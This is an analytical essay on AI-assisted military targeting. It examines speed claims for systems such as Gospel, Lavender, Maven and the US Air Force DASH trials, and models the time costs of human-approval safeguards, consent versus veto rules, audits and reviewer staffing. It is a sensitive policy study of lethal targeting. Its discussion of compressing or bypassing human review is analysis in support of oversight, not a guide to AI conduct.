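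The Iran campaign is therefore good evidence that preparation before a war allows a very high strike rate once it starts, whatever the approval procedure. It is weaker evidence of the software's value, because nobody has separated AI's contribution from that of the analysts who built up the files over the years. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI cut the time for processes from hours or days to seconds, but he did not say which processes. He also said that a person always made the final decision. Old files also need rechecking, as the strike on a school at Minab showed.

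### Israel's figures for Gospel

The largest claim comes from Aviv Kochavi, the former head of the Israeli military. He told Ynet in a 2023 interview (*IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*) that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said that during the war there in May 2021, the targeting directorate and its AI produced 100 a day, and the military attacked half of them.

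Taken literally, this is a 730-fold increase. But Kochavi compared an ordinary year with the days of a war, when fighters move, talk and fire rockets, revealing where they are. Some increase would have come without any software. JNS's *IDF identifies as many targets in a month as it did* reports an earlier speech in which he said only that the army now produced a year's worth of targets in "a month or two". He credited that six- to twelvefold increase to connecting existing sensors to AI, with hardly any new sensors added.

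Tal Mimran, a law lecturer who has worked for the Israeli government on targeting, gave another estimate to the American broadcaster NPR. He said a group of 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while Gospel and the systems that feed it could suggest around 200 in 10 to 12 days. Brumfiel (2023), in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, calculates that this is at least 50 times faster. That figure doesn't account for the people who work with the system. If 200 members of the directorate worked on those targets, ten times the number in Mimran's group, the gain per person would be closer to fivefold. The two totals may also cover different things, since Gospel's suggestions still have to go to an analyst.

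The Israeli figures are hard to reconcile. The 2021 war lasted eleven days, so 100 targets a day would total about 1,100, but Brumfiel reports that only about 200 of the 1,500 targets struck came from Gospel. Kochavi was most likely describing the output of the whole directorate, including its human staff, and Gospel probably accounted for a modest part of it.

The share attacked is also weak evidence about approval. Officers may have rejected the other half as doubtful or too dangerous to civilians. They may equally have run out of aircraft or time, or kept the targets for another war. Kochavi's figure would be evidence of heavy screening if most of the unstruck targets were rejected, but if most were spare, it would show that Israel already had more targets than it could use.

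It is also unclear whether Gospel produces finished targets. Sylvia thinks it unlikely that any army would let software do this, because the software would have to weigh the reliability of many kinds of source, combine them with older records and estimate civilian casualties. He finds it more plausible that the software identifies patterns and places of interest, which people then use to build targets. Two sources in a report carried by the NZ Herald described more automation in at least one step, saying that software used in Gaza estimated the number of civilians at risk by combining drone footage with counts of smartphones connecting to nearby masts. Two former senior officers said an internal audit had found that some of the Arabic-language tools could not understand important slang.

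After the 2021 war, an American group that promotes military cooperation with Israel found that Gospel's training data had plenty of examples of targets but lacked examples of things analysts had examined and rejected, because the military had not kept them. A system trained on few rejections is likely to nominate too many targets. The excess nominations make its daily total look impressive, but they also increase the time reviewers need. The group's vice president hoped the military had since corrected the problem.

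### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has come closest to a controlled comparison of people and machines. In 2025 it ran three trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). They tested the work done between identifying a target and getting a commander's approval to attack, such as choosing a weapon or planning a route.

The defence news site Breaking Defense, citing an official release, reported that crews with software in the first trial handled twice as many problems as crews without it and found three times as many valid solutions. The software's error rate was about the same as people's.

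The second trial was about choosing the best available weapon against a known target. Developers from seven teams watched battle management crews work by hand, then spent two weeks building tools to help them. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than people alone, with similar accuracy. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

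That is some 300 solutions to each problem, and a commander can carry out only one or two. One tool had a validity rate of 70%, so about 90 of every 300 solutions would be faulty. Its developers could have raised the rate above 90% with a single adjustment. An official who discussed the trial with Breaking Defense (2025) said that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. An officer who spent one minute on each of 300 options would need five hours to review them all. A better tool would show the officer three good options, so the number of solutions is a poor measure of the software's value.

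The most impressive result came from the third trial, in which British and Canadian officers joined the Americans in a simulated battle that called for longer plans, covering things like fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. People took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48% of them were workable. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were workable, according to *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, by Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer.

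The 97% figure is for the best tool, but it is compared with typical human performance. A fairer test would have compared the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. The simulation could not fully represent weather, which the earlier software had got wrong, so people added airfield closures and delays by hand. Henley does not say how many plans the percentages are based on or who judged the plans. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted the result with other recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms had made subtle errors.

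Even so, the gap between 19 minutes and one is large enough that the machine would probably still be faster in a much fairer comparison. A commander could spend ten minutes examining the machine's plan and still finish eight minutes sooner. If about half of the plans that people make under pressure are unworkable, as the low human score suggests, hand-made plans need checking at least as much as the machine's. However, the trials did not test whether the targets were genuine, and a planning tool can choose an excellent weapon and route for an attack on the wrong building.

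### Spending the saved time on checks

Some supporters of the software also argue that it could make targeting more careful. If it speeds up the early steps, people have more time for approval. Votel favours using AI to help select targets because it can search far more data than people can. A better search could turn up evidence both for and against a target, if someone asks the software to look for both.

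Stewart and Hinds, two advisers to the International Committee of the Red Cross, are sceptical of this idea. They agree that collecting information more quickly and widely could help commanders reduce the risk to civilians. But they say the promise of more time for "tactical patience" (slowing down to see and understand more before attacking) risks oversimplifying how targeting works.

Their best example is pattern of life, the study of who comes and goes around a possible target. Staff can only do this in real time. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021, the head of Central Command said his forces had lacked "the luxury of time" to develop one. Stewart and Hinds add that older video of the city would have been no substitute, because the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed how people moved.

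They are right that software cannot speed up a week of watching, but it can let the watching start sooner. If analysts would have found a fuel store on the fifth day of a search and software finds it on the first, the staff has four more days to see who works there, provided it has a drone or satellite to spare. An earlier start helps little against a launcher that will leave in twenty minutes.

Stewart and Hinds also argue that people learn by planning. A staff that has spent two days building a target folder knows which reports conflicted and which facts nobody could confirm, but an approver who receives the finished folder may know neither. Some of the time the software saves is therefore time people used to spend learning about the target. If they are right, a force that automates target development should expect each approval to take longer than before to meet the same standard.

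Mimran's estimate suggests that an hour of checking per target would leave most of the gain intact. At best, his 20 officers spent a combined 60 working days on each target, or about 480 hours. A fiftyfold gain would cut that to just under ten hours, and adding an hour of checking would reduce the gain to about 45-fold. If the true gain per person was only fivefold, the hour would hardly matter, because each target would still take 96 hours to develop. An hour of checking would cancel much of the gain only when development takes minutes, as it may for a vehicle that a drone spots in the open.

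A force that has time for more checking may still choose not to do it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cites press reports that human review in Gaza lasted less than a minute, though it also says that machine learning could in theory help analysts decide much more accurately. Israel said it had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza by mid-December 2023, at a daily rate more than double that of 2021. If the reports are accurate, the army used the time it saved mainly to strike more. Mimran thinks that analysts under such pressure will be tempted to "flow with the machine". Commanders have a reason to want more strikes, because targets are easier to count and report to a superior than avoided mistakes. Tollast and colleagues, in a passage that the UK Defence Journal quotes, warn that goals such as a set number of targets in a set time can crowd out human judgement. Unless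 someone makes the extra checking compulsory, the saved time will probably go into more strikes.

### When approval becomes the next bottleneck

The ceiling argument also applies to throughput, because faster development may only move the backlog from development to approval. Suppose a staff develops 25 targets a day and its approvers can properly consider 60, so approval causes no delay. If software raises development to 250 a day, strikes can rise only to 60 a day, so a tenfold increase in development yields at most a 2.4-fold increase in approved targets. After a week, 1,330 targets are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 22 days for an approver, by which time someone should check it again.

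This is a sound objection to the largest claims. But the approvers can now choose their 60 from a much longer list, and that wider choice may be worth more than the additional targets themselves. In Bosnia in 1995, analysts had developed 444 targets, and the United Nations and NATO approved 87 for the planned campaign, which Smith counts as a success.

Choosing targets well also takes work, however. Tollast and colleagues consider what a British force would face against a Russian army of several divisions. Their example has 170 drone crews, and an army at full strength would also have 40 to 45 headquarters and support units giving off radio signals, along with scores of air defence systems. Sensors could quickly detect hundreds of possible targets. Some evidence from Ukraine suggests that hunting drone crews draws reconnaissance away from supply depots, whose loss would hurt the enemy more.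 Tollast and colleagues fear that fast, decentralised targeting could wear an enemy down without defeating it. If staff passed every detection to the approvers, drone crews would fill the queue.

Sylvia raises the objection in another form. Commanders would probably want several people to cross-check a machine's nomination, which would occupy many of the directorate's analysts and cancel "at least some" of the efficiency. That seems right, though it doesn't show that checking would cancel all of it. The analysts who used to gather the data are the obvious people to do the checking, but they would need training, and they would not be available if the army had already counted their time as saved. Hart wants ten times the capacity from the same number of people, and Tollast and colleagues expect the new systems to reduce the number of staff that targeting needs, so neither plan leaves many analysts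 free to check.

Approval also goes faster when the work that reaches the approver is better. Smith attributes much of NATO's slowness in approving targets during the Kosovo war to poor preparation. Nobody had made a coherent study of Serbia's military weaknesses, so the staff struggled to explain why each strike was necessary, and allied governments took longer to agree. Software that helped analysts assemble the evidence and state the military purpose could have shortened the approvals without weakening them. It would have done less to ease the governments' fear of losing public support, which other historians of the war consider the main reason those governments passed over so many targets.

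A force that strikes hundreds of targets a day may run short of munitions, or of analysts to assess the results, before approval becomes the bottleneck. In Iraq in 2003, the cell that assigned 2,000 targets for attack in three weeks worked faster than the damage assessors, and planners had little idea how much progress they were making. Over Kosovo, slow assessment led NATO to use precision weapons on unnecessary repeat attacks.

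## What each safeguard requires and how long it takes

Typing one sentence takes an officer far less time than waiting for a drone, so whether checking uses up the time the software saved depends on which checks a force requires. Hardly anyone has published timings for individual safeguards, so the best place to start is how quickly officers approve targets now.

### How long an approval takes now

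In a February 2024 Bloomberg report, a US Army officer estimated that Maven allowed 80 targeting decisions an hour, compared with 30 without it. That reduces the time per decision from two minutes to 45 seconds. This is one person's estimate, and it does not separate time spent looking at the target from time spent moving between screens. If opening different systems took 90 of the original 120 seconds and Maven cut that to 15, the officer would still have 30 seconds to think about each target, but Maven may also have reduced the time spent thinking.

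By this estimate, safeguards could add about 75 seconds to each decision before the officer was back to 30 decisions an hour. Even then, the force would keep whatever time it had saved in finding and preparing the targets.

In early 2024, Maven's image-recognition software was finding rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea, according to the Bloomberg newsletter *The AI warfare era* (2024). Palantir has since added language models. A former Maven technology chief quoted by CSIS says these absorb thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. The journalist Katrina Manson says the models raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, as GZERO Media (2026) reports. She also warns that the ability to cross-check is eroding. Neither account gives a new figure for the time a person spends on each decision, but we can calculate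 how many people would be needed to review 5,000 targets a day at different review times.

| Time spent on each target | Hours of review a day | Reviewers on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 7 | 1 |
| 45 seconds | 63 | 8 |
| 2 minutes | 167 | 21 |
| 20 minutes | 1,667 | 209 |

Increasing the review time per target from 45 seconds to two minutes would take 13 more reviewers, which is very few for an armed force the size of America's. Spending twenty minutes on every target would be a much bigger commitment, and a force would probably reserve reviews that long for doubtful or dangerous cases.

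The other well-known figure is the 20 seconds that Israeli officers reportedly spent on each Lavender recommendation. The Israeli military called the published figures "baseless in fact", according to a 2026 article about commanders' responsibility for AI targeting on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. No independent timing exists to settle the dispute.

### Separating the finder from the approver

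In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, recommends that one person find a target with AI and another approve the strike. An analyst who has spent ten minutes following a lorry may want it to be a launcher, and a second person has less invested in the answer. The approver looks at the finder's evidence, makes a separate judgement and records it under their own name. American forces already handle most dynamic targets roughly this way. Where a small unit has nobody to spare, Talbert suggests a short pause or some other second check.

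Talbert acknowledges that having one person find targets and another approve them strains manpower and adds delay, but gives no timings. The main burden is the second person, because separation need not reduce throughput. The finder can start on the next target while the approver considers the last one. If each of them takes 45 seconds, a target takes 90 seconds in total, but the pair still finishes one every 45 seconds.

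This safeguard becomes a formality when the approver reads only the finder's summary or accepts the assurance that "the AI already checked that", which Talbert considers one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre. If both people rely on the same machine label, their two reviews amount to little more than one check.

The Cove proposes a narrower rule: a second officer reviews only strikes that meet some criterion, such as a high probability of civilian harm or a recommendation from an ally's software. Each unit would set the second officer's rank and the longest delay allowed. The proposal does not specify what happens when that time runs out. The second officer's agreement is necessary only if the strike lapses at that point. If it goes ahead instead, the officer can only object, and one too busy to review strikes in time will in effect approve them all.

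### Judging before seeing the score

Recognition software usually attaches a confidence score to each label, and a reviewer who sees "94%" before looking at the picture may well find what the score led them to expect. Talbert would show the analyst the recommendation but hide the score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement. If the system keeps the first answer and any later change, a supervisor can see how often analysts change their answers after seeing the score.

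Mechanically, the safeguard adds one click. Talbert says selective use would not meaningfully slow operations, which is plausible, though nobody has published a measurement. Most of the extra time would come from analysts who used to rely on the number and would now have to look for themselves.

Hiding the score leaves the label visible, and a box marked "launcher" also suggests an answer. A stricter version would show some images without labels, which would take longer because the analyst would have to identify the object from scratch. Analysts can also get around the rule by agreeing immediately so that the score appears. If testers found that a system is wrong one time in ten and analysts agree with 99% of its recommendations, the analysts are probably doing this.

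Other proposals would show people the score sooner. The Cove proposes that the operator read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and its data source, and that the commander acknowledge each one aloud before authorising the strike. This can be combined with hiding the score if the analyst judges without it and the commander then hears both the score and the analyst's first answer. Using the score to decide which cases a person reviews first is harder to reconcile with hiding it, because a target's place in the queue would reveal the score.

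### A reason in one sentence

Talbert would also require the decision-maker to state briefly why the target meets the criteria at that moment, with authorisation paused if they cannot. Typing a 20-word sentence takes about half a minute at an ordinary 40 words a minute, and saying it takes about eight seconds. At Bloomberg's rate of 45 seconds a decision, typing would reduce the officer's output from 80 decisions an hour to 48, and speaking would reduce it to about 68. Both are still well above 30 an hour. Unclear cases would take longer to explain, but a pause is most useful in those cases.

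The weakness is that an officer can write "valid military target, meets criteria" about every target. Talbert expects "ritualized compliance" wherever commanders treat the sentence as paperwork. A unit could reduce this by requiring a fact specific to the target, such as "launch tubes visible on the 14:10 video, same vehicle that fired at 13:50". It should also stop the software from drafting the sentence, because an officer who only signs the software's reason for its own recommendation adds no independent judgment.

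Military lawyers could use a script in a similar way. The Cove offers five questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI, whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate, and what the lawyer would ask with ten more seconds. In the article's opening scenario, the commander has 90 seconds to decide and the lawyer has 30 seconds to advise, which leaves six seconds for each question. Nobody can assess proportionality from scratch in six seconds, so the script would work only if the lawyer were confirming work that someone had already done.

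### Getting to the source evidence

This safeguard gives the reviewer quick access to the evidence behind a recommendation, such as the video, the intercept and the time of each. Talbert criticizes screens that take one click to approve a target but five to question it, and wants challenging a recommendation to be as easy as accepting it.

Talbert took part in a training exercise in which role-players tried to avoid AI surveillance of a hotel. One of them left by a side exit with his head down, wearing a simple disguise, and the software ranked that camera's feed below others with more confident matches. After a report suggested he had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised him by his uneven walk. The analyst could do this because the original video was still available. A screen that showed only the best matches would have hidden the mistake.

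Talbert therefore wants software to show rival explanations and alternative targets as well as its first choice. A reviewer who examined two alternatives as carefully as the recommended target would take about three times as long. The extra review might be worthwhile for a building in a city, but a commander would hardly want it for every tank in an open field.

Opening a source might take a few seconds if the system links to it directly, or several minutes if the analyst has to ask another agency for it. No published figures show which is more common. Some software cannot explain its answers. Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer, writes for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a study of AI methods for targeting ruled out several for this reason. He considers this a legal obstacle as well as a technical one, because the commander has to justify the strike.

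It is easy to log that a reviewer opened the video, but this doesn't prove that they checked it, because someone in a hurry can open it and immediately close it. A log is better evidence of neglect, because a reviewer who never opened the video cannot have checked it.

### Checking the age of the data

Software can block a strike if the last sighting of the target is older than a set limit. This takes no staff time when the sighting is recent. When it is too old, someone has to find a sensor to look again, which may take minutes or hours.

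The limit also determines how long a person can deliberate. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) describes a simulated group of drones and ground robots that needed a supervisor's authorisation before starting a mission. When the supervisor answered after zero, five or ten seconds, the mission went ahead in all 20 runs at each setting. When the supervisor took 20 seconds, the mission never went ahead because the evidence had expired. The designers intended this, and conclude that whoever sets the limit should consider how long people need to decide as well as how often the sensors send data.

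A limit of a few seconds suits a moving threat in a simulation, but a reasonable limit for a fuel store could be days. The force can keep a sensor on a launcher during the review so that the evidence stays fresh, but it cannot then use that sensor to search for anything else.

An age check can fail because the software reads the wrong date. If an analyst corrects the spelling of a site's name, the file may show today's date even though nobody has observed the site for years. The check needs the date of the last observation, and someone must have entered it correctly.

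One safeguard requires a second independent source to confirm the target, and a related one requires a last look for civilians before the weapon is released. Both depend mainly on whether a suitable sensor is available.

### A minimum review time

ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule and notify Congress, and defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt. ARI says that people given less than about three seconds cannot form a minimal understanding of a situation, and that extra time helps less after about seven.

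ARI cites a laboratory study of how quickly people in automated cars grasp what is happening on the road, and a military report on telling friend from foe. A driver can see the other cars through the windscreen, but an approver may need to know who owns a lorry, which looking at it for longer won't reveal. The studies are therefore better evidence that three seconds is too short than that seven seconds is nearly enough.

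ARI's own account of the 2003 Iraq war supports this. The operator of a Patriot air defence battery that shot down a British Tornado had less than ten seconds, and ARI concludes that an operator in that position is only witnessing a machine's decision. A five-second minimum would still allow operators to be put in that position. ARI presents the minimum as a necessary first condition, alongside training and better screens. It would stop a person from approving targets as fast as they could click.

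The rule would have little effect on the officer in the Bloomberg report, who already took nine times as long as it requires. It would prevent one commander from personally making the 1,000 decisions an hour that leaders of the 18th Airborne Corps hope for, because that pace allows 3.6 seconds for each. Two commanders could lawfully split those decisions. A two-minute minimum would limit each approver to 30 decisions an hour, the rate without Maven.

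A timer makes the approver wait but doesn't ensure that they review the target. The approver may look at something else until the button lights up, and a unit could defeat the rule by putting 50 targets on one screen and waiting five seconds for the whole batch.

### Consent and veto

A consent rule requires a person to agree before the machine acts, while a veto rule lets it act unless a person objects in time. A veto seems like an easy way to keep a person involved without slowing the machine. Researchers have compared the two rules in simulations.

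Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, had 41 people supervise four simulated drones looking for a safe route for a convoy. The drones photographed soldiers, who could be friendly, enemy or neutral. Each five-minute mission had about two dozen soldiers, or roughly one every 12 seconds. The software mislabelled two of them and missed another two.

Each participant tried four arrangements. In "manual" they labelled each photograph themselves, and in "advice" they did so after seeing the software's suggestion. In "consent" the software filled in the label and they confirmed or changed it. In "veto" the software filed the label without confirmation, and they could correct it afterwards.

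| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score (lower is easier) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| People who chose a wrong route, out of 41 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Consent and veto both did better than the other arrangements on accuracy and workload, and the small differences between the two were not statistically significant. But participants left the largest share of the software's wrong labels uncorrected under veto. In this task, switching from consent to veto saved people almost no effort and made them less likely to fix mistakes. Neither arrangement improved much on the software, which would have got about 85% of the labels right on its own.

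More than half of the participants had never flown a drone, and no weapons were fired. Participants could also correct a label after the software had filed it, but a veto that comes too late doesn't stop a strike.

Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested a veto over weapons. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. In the most automated version, the software showed a warning up to 30 seconds ahead, then armed and fired on its own unless the supervisor vetoed it. Headquarters sometimes cancelled a target by chat message, and a supervisor who missed the message might let a drone destroy the target anyway.

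People destroyed seven cancelled targets when plans changed often and one when plans seldom changed. Those with only a veto made more of these mistakes than those using the two intermediate versions, and Cummings and Mitchell suspect they had come to trust the software too much. But those who armed and fired everything by hand also made more mistakes than the intermediate groups, so overload may explain the mistakes as much as complacency does. Only three people used each version, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant.

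The version closest to consent had the worst overall score under a heavy workload. Cummings and Mitchell blame a feature that highlighted future bottlenecks, which led people to spend their time asking for postponements. They summarise earlier experiments that found consent better than manual control. One of those studies also found consent better than veto, but a later one found no difference.

Together, the experiments modestly support consent when a person has ten seconds or more for each target. They scored performance but did not time individual decisions, so they cannot show how many seconds a veto saves, if any. A 30-second veto window delays the shot by 30 seconds unless it runs while the weapon is getting into position, whereas a person asked for consent might answer in five.

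The rules also fail differently when the approver is distracted or the enemy jams the radio link. The force loses the target under a consent rule, but the strike goes ahead under a veto rule. A force defending a ship may prefer that the strike go ahead, while a force bombing a town should prefer to lose the target.

A consent step also has to be unmistakable. After the Tornado was shot down, the US Army put Patriot launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human action. Later, as ARI recounts, an officer ordered launchers to "ready" in preparation, and the system automatically engaged a friendly aircraft. The officer had given the required consent without knowing or remembering that the order would have that effect.

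### Approving a target bank before the war

A force can also do the checking before speed matters. When it builds a target bank, reviewers see the whole folder on each target, can ask for new images and may take days over a difficult site. They record an approval with conditions, such as a type of bomb or a time of day when the building is empty. Once war starts, someone only has to confirm that the conditions still hold.

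Analysts then have to keep the files current. If a bank holds 4,000 targets and each takes ten minutes a month to recheck, the work takes 667 hours a month, or a little more than four full-time analysts, plus satellite time for new pictures. That is a small demand on a national military. Software can help, as in the Israeli target banks that Tollast and colleagues describe, but an automatic update is useful only if it detects the change that matters. A fuel store may look the same from above after a heating company takes it over.

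Advance approval becomes a formality when a board approves the target bank in bulk. A board that approved 4,000 targets in two eight-hour days would spend about 14 seconds on each, less than the time reportedly spent on each Lavender target. Advance approval can also become a formality later, if officers treat an old approval as permission and skip the confirmation.

### Approving a class of target in an area

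A commander can approve a description of a target instead of a particular launcher's position, which nobody can approve months ahead. The order might cover one model of launcher, in one valley, until six in the evening, provided no building stands within 200 metres. A crew or a machine then determines whether an object fits the description. The commander may spend hours on the order, but the strike does not then have to wait for further approval.

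Under class approval, the safeguard depends entirely on the description of the target and on whatever recognises it. The commander needs to know how often the software confuses that launcher with civilian lorries in similar terrain and weather, and how many civilians use the valley. Test results from elsewhere may not help. ARI reports that Maven's image recognition was first trained on pictures from the Middle East and was of little use in Ukraine until the Americans added Ukrainian images.

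An error in a class approval can repeat in every strike made under it, rather than affecting one strike as an error in an individual approval does. If a force attacks 200 objects under one order and recognition is right 95% of the time, about ten attacks will be on the wrong object.

Sari (2026), a University of Exeter working paper, observes that weapons that choose their own targets have so far mainly attacked plainly military objects, such as missiles and aircraft, where few civilians are present and this risk is low. Sari expects AI to extend their use to more kinds of targets and places. A score threshold for suspected militants, as reported for Lavender, is a form of class approval used where this risk is highest.

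If approval becomes a formality, it will probably happen when orders are renewed. An order that made sense for an empty valley on Monday may still be in force on Thursday, when refugees are using the road, because extending it takes one signature and rewriting it takes an afternoon.

### Human review of exceptions

The British principle of "automation by default, human by exception" could describe two different systems. In one, software passes messages, compares positions with the no-strike list and matches weapons to targets, while people handle unusual cases and approve every strike. In the other, software also approves ordinary strikes, and people see only the exceptions. The British defence ministry's stated policy is "context-appropriate human involvement", which does not make clear which system is meant. Tollast and colleagues found that practitioners had no common understanding of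 how their roles would change.

Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College give a detailed design for the first system in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*. They worried that satellites and AI might produce thousands of detections that then waited for an analyst. In their design, a controller decides how much human review each target gets before the final approval, which a person always gives.

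The controller chooses the level of human involvement using two scores from 0 to 100, the software's confidence and the risk tolerance the commander sets on a dial. A score can belong partly to two categories. In the designers' example, a confidence of 66 counts as half "moderate" and half "high", and a risk tolerance of 33 counts as half "low" and half "moderate". Four combinations therefore apply, each with a weight of one quarter. The designers give each combination a value of 0 for minimum human involvement, 0.5 for moderate or 1 for maximum, and the controller averages these values. If three combinations called for moderate involvement and one for maximum, the average would be 0.625, which falls within the 0.25 to 0.75 range for moderate involvement.

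With maximum involvement, a person verifies the output of every step. With minimum involvement, a person sees the target only at the final approval. Moderate involvement adds to the minimum a human inspection of any step where the confidence or the estimated risk of hitting civilians or friendly troops fails a strict test.

Analysts would need 167 hours to inspect 1,000 detections at ten minutes each. If the controller sent them only a tenth of the detections, they would need 17 hours. Lowrance and colleagues had not tested the design, so nobody knows what the real fraction would be.

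The scheme is weak because it relies on the confidence score to identify doubtful cases. As ARI points out, software in unfamiliar conditions can give high confidence scores to wrong results, and those errors would skip the inspections. The final approver might assume that someone had already checked them, although under minimum involvement nobody has. The final approval therefore needs to take longer, which uses up part of the time saved.

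Crifasi wants doctrine to fix the points at which a person must intervene. This would save less time on easy targets, but a fixed rule is simpler to train for and enforce, and a commander under pressure could not remove it by changing a setting.

### Auditing a sample afterwards

An audit examines past decisions, so it does not delay any strike. Reviewers take a sample of those decisions, re-examine the evidence along with anything the force has learned since, and judge whether each approval was sound. An audit comes too late to help people killed in a mistaken strike, but it can reveal a fault that would otherwise recur, or an approver who never rejects anything.

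The sample does not have to be large. If 2% of approvals are wrong, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At 20 minutes each, those reviews would take 50 hours. It would take a larger sample to estimate the error rate accurately or to find a rare fault that affected only one kind of vehicle.

Auditors need good records, and Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, list what a system should log, including the model and its version, the prompts, the rules triggered, what people did and what happened afterwards. The version matters because an update can change how the software behaves, so an investigator who tests the new version may not be able to reproduce the old mistake. The Cove would have each unit send these records to its parent formation, which might notice patterns too faint for one unit to see.

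Auditors should sample rejected nominations as well as approved strikes, both to catch wrongful rejections and to give developers the negative examples that Gospel's training data lacked. Lowrance and colleagues also want analysts to search some of the raw imagery without cues from the AI, because reviewing the software's nominations cannot reveal the targets it missed.

An audit is of little use if the unit chooses which of its own cases are reviewed. If auditors see only the evidence that misled the approver, such as a photograph of an object that looks like a launcher, they will probably make the same mistake. They also need later images, reports from the ground and the findings of outside investigators. Tollast and colleagues note that little detailed public data exists on whether recent operations carried out their checks properly, and they hope that armed forces are testing this internally.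 If those forces also log when each step begins and ends, they already have the timings that outsiders lack.

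## When a review step costs targets

With so few published timings, estimating the cost of a review means starting with invented numbers and then comparing the results with real wars.

### The delay to a single target

In an illustrative case, a staff takes 9.5 hours to develop a target and half an hour to approve it. Software then makes development 50 times faster, cutting it to about 11 minutes. Approval still takes 30 minutes, so the total falls from ten hours to about 41 minutes. The process is now about 14 times as fast, and approval's share of the total time rises from 5% to 72%.

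By Amdahl's law, if work that took a share f of the original time becomes k times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / [(1 − f) + f/k] times faster. Here f is 0.95 and k is 50. However fast the software gets, the half hour of approval remains, so the whole process cannot become more than 1 / (1 − f), or 20, times faster.

This is why approval attracts so many complaints once the software arrives. Doubling the software's speed would save less than six minutes, while halving the approval time would save 15. But even if the commander doubled the approval time to an hour, the process would still be more than eight times as fast as it was by hand. Approval would have to take 9.8 hours to cancel the gain.

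Approval time offsets much more of the gain for targets that were already quick to develop. If a drone crew needs five minutes to develop a target and a commander needs five to approve it, the same 50-fold improvement in development speed makes the whole process not quite twice as fast. Doubling the approval time would then eliminate the gain.

### How many reviewers a force needs

The worry at the hearing that Oliverio covered was whether people can keep up with the machine. That is a matter of throughput, which a force can raise by adding people.

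Suppose a force nominates 1,000 targets a day, about as many as the United States struck on its first day in Iran, and two reviewers spend ten minutes each on every nomination. That is 333 hours of work a day, which 14 posts filled round the clock could just manage. Keeping reviewers busy only 60% of the time would take about 23 posts, or 69 people on three shifts a day, and roughly 100 people after allowing for days off. Leaders of the 18th Airborne Corps hope for 1,000 decisions an hour, which would take 333 posts with the same two ten-minute reviews, even if nobody was ever idle.

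The idle time prevents queues. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to people who review AI output in fields such as customer service and software. For a single reviewer, it gives:

average wait = [ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + c²) / 2] × m

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, m is the average length of a review, and c measures how much reviews vary in length (the standard deviation divided by the average). If reviews average ten minutes and c is 1, the average wait is 15 minutes when the reviewer is busy 60% of the time, an hour and a half at 90%, and more than 16 hours at 99%.

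A team that shares one queue does far better, because whoever is free takes the next case. If nominations arrive at a steady average rate, the equivalent formula for a team gives a wait for each review of almost an hour and a half with 14 posts, a little over two minutes with 16, and about a second with 23. A team of 23 is therefore mainly protection against surges, since it can clear 69 targets an hour and an average of 42 arrive.

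Pooling works only if the reviewers can stand in for one another. When every case must go to the one general or lawyer on duty, the formula for a single reviewer applies. Lowrance and colleagues propose giving several officers authority to approve targets and letting a busy headquarters pass some targets to a quieter one that covers the same area.

Overload also makes the reviews worse. Bartolucci and Vivo show mathematically that when a queue builds up, the rational response is to let more of the machine's output through unchecked and spend less time reviewing the rest, because each minute of review now delays more cases. A force with only enough reviewers for an average day should therefore expect its least careful checking when it is busiest.

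Missed errors can also create more work. If 5% of nominations each cause the same staff ten hours of later work, such as investigating a mistaken strike, the average work per nomination rises from 20 minutes to 50. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, AI relieves an overloaded team only if review and the expected repairs together take less time than doing the job by hand.

Extra posts shorten the queue but not the review itself. Two people take 20 minutes to review a target one after the other, and ten if they work side by side.

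### Whether the target is still there

Some targets will leave during those ten minutes. Gaver, Jacobs and Samorodnitsky (2003), in *Modeling and Analysis of Uncertain Time-Critical Tasking Problems (UTCTP)*, treat targets as impatient customers, who walk out if nobody serves them in time. The simplest version assumes that a target is equally likely to leave in any given minute, however long it has already stayed. The chance that it remains after a review is then:

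s = exp(−t/T)

Here t is the length of the review, T is the mean dwell time, and exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. The formula gives these losses:

| Length of review | Lost if mean dwell time is 5 minutes | Lost if it is 30 minutes | Lost if it is 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 10% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 2 minutes | 33% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 5 minutes | 63% | 15% | 0.3% |
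| 20 minutes | 98% | 49% | 1.4% |

The share of targets lost depends only on the ratio of t to T. A ten-second check on a target that stays for a minute on average loses the same 15% as a five-minute check on one that stays for half an hour. Time in a queue also counts towards t, so a force with too few reviewers loses targets before anyone looks at them.

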